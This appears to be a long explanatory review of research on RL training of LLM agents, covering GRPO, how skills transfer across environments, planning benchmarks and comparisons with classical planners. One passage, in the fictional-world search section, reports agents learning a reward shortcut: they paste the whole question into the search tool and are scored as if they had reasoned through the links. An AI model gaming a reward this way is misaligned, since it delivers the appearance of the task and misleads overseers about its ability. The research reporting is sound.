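In a simulated courier company, the model makes four separate attempts at the delivery with the locked gate. An attempt scores 1 if the parcel reaches the clinic by noon and 0 otherwise. In the first attempt, the model waits for the gate to open and delivers on time. In the second, it sends the van away at nine, and in the third, it forgets to load the parcel. In the fourth, it sends the van to the wrong depot, but corrects the mistake and delivers at 11:50. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

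Each attempt then gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The mean here is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25, the standard deviation about 0.43, and the advantages +1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. A rare success therefore has more influence than a common one.

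Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To stop one group of attempts from changing the model too much, GRPO maximises a cautious version of this:

J = average of [ min(rᵢAᵢ, clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD ]

Here rᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. If ε is 0.2, the first term stops growing once a successful attempt has become 20% more likely, or a failed one 20% less likely. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

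All the actions in an attempt share one advantage, so training on the fourth attempt makes the trip to the wrong depot more likely, along with the recovery. Over many groups this mostly averages out, because mistakes are more common in attempts that fail. But training also reinforces any habit that helps in the practice environment, whether or not it would help elsewhere.

### Large gains at home, small gains away

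In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open Alibaba model from 2024. Each copy was trained in one of five environments and then tested in all five. The environments were the WebShop shopping site, the ALFWorld household, the BabyAI grid world, SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, and TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft.

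The table shows the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's scores before RL and how many points they changed after training in each environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9* | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9* | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3* | +4.9 | +11.0 |
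| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4* | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8* |

\* The model trained in this environment.

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively.

Within one environment, practice carried over to harder tasks. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. RL clearly improves performance on the kind of task the model trained on, which is the modest claim about planning data.

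Transfer was narrower than the 3.4-point average suggests. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of training environment and unseen test environment, but BabyAI accounts for more than 60% of the total gain. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, so an agent trained elsewhere doesn't have to learn new commands. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain falls to 1.7 points. In ALFWorld and SearchQA, scores fell slightly on average. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules and uninformative feedback. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

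The largest gain was in WebShop, where training in SearchQA raised the score from 28.6 to 47.1. A convincing explanation is that both environments require knowing what to type into a search box. In a WebShop run that Xi and colleagues examined, the original model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search box and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and chose the right item. A model trained in ALFWorld had not learned this skill, and when it was wrong in SearchQA, it kept repeating almost the same search.

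The largest loss is harder to explain. After the 7B model trained in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think it had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions and did poorly without them. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the lists may have contributed to the 7B model's fall, but training in BabyAI doesn't always produce that dependence.

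Models also lost track of the task more often in environments they hadn't been trained in. In WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier actions accounted for 4.3% of failures among models trained there and 21.9% among models trained elsewhere. So even keeping track of one's own actions, which sounds like a general execution skill, depended partly on familiarity with the site.

### Does a second environment help?

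One remedy is to train in more environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. The model usually kept what it had learned in the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training. It scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 scored by a model trained only there. Training in all five environments, either in turn or mixed together, produced a model that did well in all of them.

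Agents trained in two environments are more useful, but mainly because fewer of the test environments were new to them. In the three environments that each pair left out, the average gain over the original model was 3.8 points, only slightly more than the 3.4 from training in one. Results varied widely between pairs. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, while adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut it from 38.3 to 23.0. Order also seemed to matter. The TextCraft score was 40.6 after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after the reverse order. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because TextCraft's test has only 100 tasks.

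*LatentGym* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its agents face a series of tasks with a shared hidden structure, so what they learn in early tasks can help in later ones. Agents trained across several environments earned 19% more reward on average than agents trained in one. In all four environments excluded from training, the trained agents ended the series with a higher reward than the original model. The skill may have carried over better because the agents were practising adaptation itself.

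Both studies used far fewer environments than the thousands Barnett and colleagues have in mind. DeepSeek has since trained its V3.2 model in a much larger collection of synthetic environments.

### When better transfer means smaller losses

Developers who can't train an agent in thousands of environments have to choose a few. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for the properties that make an environment useful for training when nobody knows where the agent will be used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in WebShop, ALFWorld, the science laboratory SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can easily get it permanently stuck.

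The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first trained it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then ran RL three times in each environment and averaged the results.

| RL environment | Change there | Average change in the other three | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt |
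|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 points | −2.2 points | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu and colleagues measure how much information the agent has to process at each step by counting characters, and how much planning a task needs by counting steps. Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which are fairly high on both measures, did the least harm to performance in other environments. WebShop needs less planning, and ALFWorld gives the agent less to read. They conclude that developers should prefer environments that provide a lot of information at each step and require complex planning, even if they are unrealistic.

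Liu and colleagues mostly rank the environments against each other, which makes the harm easy to overlook. None of the 12 scores in unfamiliar environments rose. "Better generalization" here means the model lost less of an ability it already had. This result is useful to a developer, but it doesn't support the claim that practice transfers.

The measure of planning is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, so an environment where the model often fails gets a high figure, no matter why it fails. The four figures are in the same order as the starting model's failure rates, so the advice might just be to practise on tasks that the model often fails.

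Liu and colleagues emphasize that training on Sokoban carried over better than training in the more realistic ALFWorld. Tasks in SciWorld resemble those in ALFWorld, since both involve finding and using objects. Yet training on Sokoban lowered the model's SciWorld score less, from 18.0% to 13.0%, than training in ALFWorld, which lowered it to 10.0%. But the ALFWorld model had also changed more, gaining 60.6 points in ALFWorld, while the Sokoban model gained 35.7 points in Sokoban. When Liu and colleagues continued the Sokoban training until the gain reached 68.4 points, the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, which eliminated the advantage there. In WebShop the Sokoban model was still ahead, at 36.9% against 30.5%. Realism may well matter little, but this comparison is weaker evidence for that than it first appears, and Liu and colleagues themselves call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

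The study's better evidence comes from changing one environment instead of comparing four. In half of the training attempts, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall in ALFWorld. Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than after training without the additions. After WebShop training, for example, the ALFWorld score was 25.8% with the added text and 17.0% without it. That was the only one of the 15 scores above the starting model's. Adding distracting text is an easy way to make an agent less dependent on the exact appearance of its practice environment, but in these experiments it mostly made the drop in scores smaller.

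### What earlier training protects

Liu and colleagues also ran RL on a version of the model that had skipped the SFT stage and had only a short period of RL in WebShop beforehand. After RL on Sokoban, the WebShop success rate fell by 56% of its earlier value in the version without SFT and by 11% in the version with it. After RL in WebShop, the ALFWorld success rate fell by 58% without SFT and by 22% with it. The SFT data covered both WebShop and ALFWorld.

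The SFT data didn't cover Sokoban, where the effect was reversed. After RL in WebShop, the success rate in Sokoban hardly changed in the version without SFT but fell by 36% in the version with it. So SFT protected the abilities it covered but made RL more damaging to one it left out. The SFT data from ALFWorld and WebShop consisted of the model's own runs, and Liu and colleagues hadn't removed the failures. Familiarity with an environment may therefore be enough to protect performance there, without any examples of how to succeed. For a developer, this makes the breadth of the data used before RL as important as the choice of RL environment.

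Written reasoning made an even bigger difference. A model that wrote out its reasoning while training in ALFWorld scored 30.5% in WebShop, but one trained and tested without reasoning scored 1.0%. Reasoning mattered much less in ALFWorld, where the version without SFT succeeded more often without reasoning (77%) than with it (73%). A developer who tested only in ALFWorld might reasonably have turned reasoning off to save money.

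### Practising on planning problems alone

Agent environments mix planning with commands, page layouts and other local details. Problems that contain only planning leave these details out, so any gain from practising on them is more likely to be a gain in planning. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates such problems in more than 30 categories, including exam timetables, nurses' rosters, power supply and evacuation routes. The text of each problem contains all the necessary information, and a language model grades the answer against a checklist.

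In one problem, a workshop has six shifts over three days, each with time for 12 batches. It has to finish six orders, 70 batches in all, by their due dates, with raw material that arrives in limited amounts each morning. One model's plan met nearly all the requirements but completed only 69 batches, so the last order was late.

Near misses of this kind are common. On 467 test problems, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting satisfied 92% of the individual requirements but got only 63% of the plans completely right. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 88% and got 53% right, while Qwen3-8B satisfied 23% and got none right. Newer versions of the leading models have since been released, but the errors are still informative because they came mostly from working out the plan and rarely from formatting it. For all 11 models whose failures Zhao and colleagues classified, wrong calculations or assignments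 were the most common error, at 61% to 84% of failures, and a wrong format accounted for at most 3.4%.

Zhao and colleagues then used GRPO to train an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 300 problems. They compared it with models trained on similar numbers of problems from other sources. TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel are existing travel-planning tests, and their scores below are the share of plans that met every requirement. The last column is the average score on three tests of following complicated instructions.

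| Training problems | TravelPlanner | ChinaTravel | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 50.9% | 38.7% |
| Written by people | 33.9% | 52.4% | 41.8% |
| Generated, best answer often unclear | – | – | 39.5% |
| Generated, clear best answer preferred | 46.9% | 58.4% | 45.8% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that practising planning improves planning on tests that the training data didn't include. The comparison problems helped much less, even though people with planning experience wrote them, so not just any 300 planning problems would have produced this gain. The result also contrasts with that of Belcamino and colleagues, whose checker-based reward left their small model at 0% in unseen PDDL domains.

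However, the model had already trained on travel itineraries, along with commuting, deliveries and vehicle dispatch, so it had met problems about budgets, bookings and opening hours, though not these particular trips. Around two thirds of the gain on ChinaTravel comes from the subset labelled easy, where the score rose from 14.6% to 29.1%. The score on the medium subset rose only from 51.4% to 52.8%. The three tests of instruction following are further from the training data, but 70% of the gain on them comes from Collie, where the model must write text that satisfies a set of constraints.

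The generated problems also needed no tools. The model received every fact at the start and wrote one plan, so it never had to discover obstacles along the way. Sun and colleagues found that large improvements in plans led to much smaller improvements in completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether their model became better at carrying out plans.

### Why a clear best answer helps

In an earlier attempt by Zhao and colleagues, training on about 1,000 generated problems gave no clear gain and made the model worse at following general instructions. They suspect that the problems had too many acceptable answers and that the checking was too lenient.

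The workshop example shows how this could happen. If the task were only to write a sensible schedule, a plan with 69 batches might satisfy 11 of 12 items on the checklist and score 0.92. If a group of attempts scored 0.92, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.83, GRPO would assign advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, as in the delivery example, even though no plan was right. The model would get better at nearly finishing the orders. When the problem has a definite best answer and the grader accepts only that answer, the model must meet all the requirements at once to earn the full score.

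The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The early batch probably differed from the later ones in other ways, and the controlled comparison with unclear answers covers instruction following but not travel. Zhao and colleagues say the explanation needs more systematic experiments. Strict grading also makes the grader's mistakes matter more. The paper faults the workshop plan for using 177 kg of material on the third day, when 174 kg arrived, but by the plan's figures 9 kg was left over from the day before.

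### Puzzles as practice for shopping

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested more distant transfer. It used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B on small versions of Sokoban or Tetris, then tested the model on other games, block stacking, mathematics, coding and WebShop.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
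| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Block stacking, in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Block stacking, 1D layout | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Block stacking, 2D layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (coding) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The researchers conclude that skills from grid games can help with real decisions. The models improved at block stacking and shopping but not at mathematics, and they got worse at coding, so the benefit wasn't general. At first sight, the gains look like what advocates of planning data hope for.

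The block-stacking results suggest that practice on Sokoban, which is played on a grid, helped the model read two-dimensional layouts rather than plan better. The model's score more than tripled when the problem appeared as a two-dimensional layout but didn't improve when it appeared in words, where the model had already scored 64.7. If the problems are otherwise comparable, the model could already plan moves quite well before the practice but had trouble reading the layout.

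Much of the WebShop gain could similarly come from learning how to respond in the test's prompt format, as with many of the gains from imitation. The *lmgame-Bench* tests used the same format as the game training, so the trained models had practised it and the original model hadn't. The original model scored only 7.0 on WebShop and reached 19.1 after training on Sokoban, but Xi and colleagues measured 28.6 for the same model without any RL. The two studies used different prompts and may have scored the runs differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

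### Learning to search in a fictional world

The largest transfer to real material comes from an environment whose facts are all invented. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to generate a world of imaginary people, with a short article about each person's family, friends, job and hobbies. Questions follow chains of up to seven relationships, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" The agent gets only the question and has to find the articles with a search tool. Because a program generates both the world and the questions, it can also compute the exact answers at almost no cost.

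Kabra and colleagues trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions and tested them on six sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Five of the sets concern the real world. All four models improved on all six sets. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 25.5 to 48.4, on a scale that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. On FRAMES, whose questions can require up to 15 steps, its score rose from 16.2 to 35.4.

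The models can't have done this by memorising facts, since the facts were useless outside the fictional world. They also did about as well in a newly generated world of the same size as in the one where they had trained, and only slightly worse in one ten times larger. The Qwen models learned to search more for questions with more links, which suggests they had learned to follow a chain of relationships one link at a time. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved without learning to adjust its number of searches, so we can't tell from the scores alone which models had learned this method.

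A comparison with training on real material strengthens the result. Kabra and colleagues trained other copies on the same number of questions about Wikipedia. On three older tests built from the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia, these copies did better than those trained on fictional material. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 56.7 with the Wikipedia training and 52.2 with the fictional training. On the three newer tests, that model did better with the fictional training.

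Two tests with equivalent questions, one using real names and the other invented ones, help to explain why. The original Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher with real names, presumably because it already knew some of the answers. Training on Wikipedia widened the gap to 11 points, while training in the fictional world closed it. In the fictional world, the model can't earn rewards by remembering answers, so it has to search.

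However, while the subject matter was new, the search tool worked the same way in training and testing, and the agent used the same markers for its searches and answers. This is therefore only a partial test of transfer to a held-out environment. Part of the gain must come from learning the required markers, especially for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 16.8 on one of the easier tests before training and 55.8 afterwards.

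Kabra and colleagues also found that more complicated questions could make the training worse. In one version, they added descriptions to the chain, as in "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice". Some combinations of details were so rare that the agent could paste the whole question into the search tool and get the right article immediately. This earned the same reward as working through the links, so the agents learned the shortcut and scored worse on real questions. The untrained model in Xi and colleagues' study already had the same habit in WebShop.

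### What the cases of transfer have in common

Transfer was largest where the agent could repeat a procedure it had practised. In Kabra and colleagues' tests, the agent used the same search tool to follow the same kind of chain. The SearchQA model could use its search skills in WebShop, and the *PlanningBench* model again had to fit bookings and times into one written plan. In most of the other combinations that Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tried, the commands, observations and goals all changed, and little carried over.

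*CrossEnv* (2026) fits this pattern. Its agents trained on tasks that each involve more than one environment, and they improved on new combinations of the training environments. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved on tasks with 24 to 28 tool calls, although no training task needed more than 14. Developers who can train an agent on every tool it will use may not need to train it on every task.

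Transfer also depends on what the agent practises within an environment. In *State2State* (2026), a model first explored SciWorld to collect situations, then practised getting from one situation to another, with no human-written tasks. This improved its results in ALFWorld, while the same number of training steps on human-written tasks produced only limited transfer. Random exploration worked better than exploration by a strong language model, apparently because it reached a wider variety of situations. The two environments have similar dynamics, so this result doesn't test transfer to a very different environment.

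A model that has learned a good method may stop using it when problems get harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studied this with written puzzles instead of agents. Each puzzle gave Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and the model had to find two different inputs that produce a given output. After RL, it solved about 90% of new puzzles of the same difficulty, and in 85% of them it used the sensible method of working backwards through the function. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of space. It solved 6% of the puzzles whose functions changed the length of the string.

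The harder puzzles used the same format as the training puzzles, and the model had earned its training reward legitimately, so neither unfamiliar commands nor a faulty reward explained its failure. Pang and Wang largely corrected the failure by replacing half of the training puzzles with ones that had exactly one answer. Guessing was less useful on these puzzles, though they were less similar to the harder tests, which asked for several answers. The share of puzzles that the model worked out properly on the harder tests nearly doubled. As with the fictional world and the workshop schedule, what carried over depended on whether the right method earned more reward than the alternatives during training.

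Most of the trained models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 30 billion. A larger model might learn a more general method from the same practice, or it might already have the method and gain less, as happened with imitation. None of the studies compared planning or agent practice with the same amount of RL on something unrelated, such as mathematics, so some of the gain that looks like transferred planning could come from better general reasoning.

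## Did general reasoning training teach models to plan?

Reasoning models were trained to reason mainly on mathematics and code. If they also plan well, agents may need less planning-specific data than its advocates suppose, though this is only a rough test. Models have become far better at formal planning since 2024, but the reason is less clear, and the improvement carries over only partly to tasks that involve using tools.

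### What researchers believed in 2024

In 2022, researchers at Arizona State University built PlanBench to test whether language models can plan. They have most often used its set of 600 Blocksworld problems, in which the model restacks three to five blocks in 2 to 16 moves. Mystery Blocksworld changes the words in these problems, so that picking up a block, for example, becomes "attack". The rules stay the same, so the change makes no difference to a conventional planner.

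Language models did much worse when the wording of the problems was disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and GPT-4 solved about 35%. No ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the words back raised its score only to 10%. The researchers concluded that ordinary models retrieve something similar from their training text instead of working out a plan.

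OpenAI had just released o1-preview, an early version of o1. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the training data had included the Mystery wording, Valmeekam and colleagues made another version with random strings for names. The model solved 37.3% of these problems, while earlier models had solved none.

But on 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. A constant error rate per move can't explain the drop, because even plans ten times as long would then have been correct about 80% of the time (0.978¹⁰). Perhaps each move was harder with more blocks, or o1-preview reached a limit on the length of its reasoning, which levelled off on harder problems. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, against 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast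 Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

Other early assessments were similar. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the PlanBench group, described reasoning models as much better than their predecessors but still fallible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview followed constraints better than GPT-4 but struggled with spatial problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested models on 93 problems from five PDDL domains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.1% without extended reasoning and 63.4% with it, a gain of only five problems. The full version of o1 also solved 63.4%.

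### Harder problems and newer models

PlanBench's problems are now too small to test the best models well. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated much harder ones. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks and need plans of over 1,000 moves. They have since updated their results with models from 2026.

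Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. Three conventional planners were run on the same 360 tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

| Model or planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
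| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

So language models can now do formal planning. GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA, the planner earlier studies often used as their standard. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. By the horizon formula, a model must get about 99.65% of steps right to have an even chance of completing 200 in a row.

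Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but that lead is less impressive than it sounds. Each model had only one attempt at each task, and chance evidently changes the totals by several tasks, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. The planners also have different strengths, so running all three would have solved at least 253 tasks.

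| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
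| Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles) | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 |

Language models did best in domains where the same sequence of actions repeats, such as Spanner and Childsnack. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and built the goal from scratch, which always works but can take far more moves than necessary. The test accepts any valid plan, so a reliable method gets full credit. Conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan.

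Classical planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-card memory. A company that already has its delivery problem in PDDL has little reason to give it to a language model. But most tasks don't come with a PDDL description, and for those tasks a model that can plan for itself is much more useful.

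### Did the models recognise the domains?

Random names hurt some models far more than others. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 41% of the tasks it had solved and GPT-5 about 26%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6%. Most of Gemini's ability therefore doesn't depend on knowing what a word like "drive" means. However, it wrote much more reasoning on the tasks with random names and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

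A model can also recognise a familiar domain by its structure, as Belcamino and colleagues' small model may have done. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. Despite the random names, the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never identified the other four domains.

With the disguise, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If it depended on remembered methods, it should have lost more in the domains it failed to recognise. This is good evidence that recall isn't the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can use remembered information about a domain without naming it, and all eight domains were public before these models existed.

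Newer models have also beaten the old PlanBench results. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help from a planner.

In the same tests, GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results above. The most likely reason is that it ran with little or no reasoning, though La Malfa and colleagues don't state the setting. Across four PlanBench tests it averaged about 28%, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6%. GPT-5-mini also graded the plans, and when it graded GPT-5.4's PlanBench answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 points. This variation is far too small to explain the gap, but it makes smaller differences in the results unreliable.

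### A sliding puzzle that defeated GPT-5

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) seems to contradict all this. Schepanowski and Ling gave four models the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking's best result was 30% of 50 puzzles solved, with a prompt that included examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle.

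Feedback helped GPT-5-Thinking considerably. After each failure, Schepanowski and Ling described the model's error, gave it the length of the shortest solution, and let it continue from the last valid position, up to three times. It then solved 68% of the puzzles, taking an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens for each one it solved.

In a further test, they gave the models a list of legal moves at every step, and no model solved a single puzzle. They conclude that the models plan badly even when a program keeps track of the board. But the set-up created a new difficulty, because the model chose one move per call and saw only the current board, the legal moves and its previous move. A run counted as a loop if the board returned to any earlier position, although the model had no record of those positions.

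Of the earlier moves, each call to the model included only the last one, so a model could have had a sensible plan on every call and still gone in circles. A model that found a shortest solution on every call would have succeeded anyway, so the test shows that none of the four could do that reliably. But it is weak evidence of whether they could make a plan and keep to it. The 30% score, from the version in which models wrote out the whole solution, is better evidence of a weakness.

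Nobody appears to have published the same test with newer models, and related results are mixed. Ithivatana and Bennett (2026) found in *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs* that ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-Expert still had difficulty pushing objects in a required order. La Malfa and colleagues tested models on Sokoban problems with very long corridors, where GPT-5 scored 34% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 76%. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80–86% on small mazes when the text listed which cells connect.

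Models may struggle partly because they misread grids written as text, and more reasoning about moves won't help much if a model is wrong about where the tiles are. Training on Sokoban, described earlier, helped a small model with block stacking when the blocks were shown as a layout but not when they were described in words.

### What deserves the credit

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training data. That data may include PDDL problems, which are an obvious choice for reasoning training because they are easy to generate and check. We know no more about Google's training data. So these results can't show that models learned to plan without planning data.

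Some models let the user turn written reasoning on or off, so a test can at least compare the same model with and without it. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using a fantasy game. The model has to work out which equipment will beat a monster, then write one complete plan for gathering the materials, making the equipment and winning the fight. The main test had nine difficulty levels, and the average task took about 40 actions at the easiest level and 663 at the hardest.

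With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 17.2% to 44.4%, and Qwen3-32B's from 1.7% to 10.0%. Claude wrote about ten times as much text with reasoning on. GPT-5 reached 83.9%, and Grok 4 had the highest score, 91.7%. But GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 31.7%, more than several reasoning models.

Written reasoning clearly improves plans. However, the scores with and without it come from the same trained model, so the difference between them measures the effect of reasoning during use. That difference doesn't show whether training on mathematics, code or planning problems taught the model to reason in a way that helps it plan.

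A training experiment can separate these, and Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one using only mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had not yet had its final tuning. One copy learned by RL, with a reward for correct final answers. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct solutions from a larger model, one on solutions written with the larger model's thinking mode on and the other on solutions written with it off.

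| Test | Before training | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| ACPBench (planning questions) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

The ACPBench scores are weaker evidence that mathematics teaches planning than they appear. ACPBench asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about plans, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation. The original model scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form. The copy trained with thinking off supports this explanation, because it gained the most on ACPBench while barely improving at competition mathematics.

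The experiment gives better evidence about side effects. RL on mathematics improved coding and left instruction following intact, while imitation made both worse. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 20 existing reasoning models, many of which had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere. An agent that gets worse at following instructions will also get worse at keeping to a traveller's budget, even if it reasons well. But none of the tests required a model to use tools, so the experiment can't show whether mathematics training produces better agents.

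### Planning when the facts are missing

PDDL files contain every fact the model needs, but an agent booking the Oslo trip has to look up flights before it can plan around them. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of planning with travel and shopping tasks. The travel agent has nine tools for searching trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and has to produce an itinerary timed to the minute, with a budget. The shopping agent has 15 tools and has to find the best combination of products and coupons.

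The researchers adjusted the underlying data so that each task had exactly one best solution, and programs checked the results. A trip counts as correct only if it meets every requirement, and a shopping basket only if it contains exactly the right products. The table shows the share of tasks that models got completely right, with written reasoning turned off and with it set to its maximum.

| Model | Travel, off | Travel, maximum | Shopping, off | Shopping, maximum |
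|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% | 8.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 42.5% |

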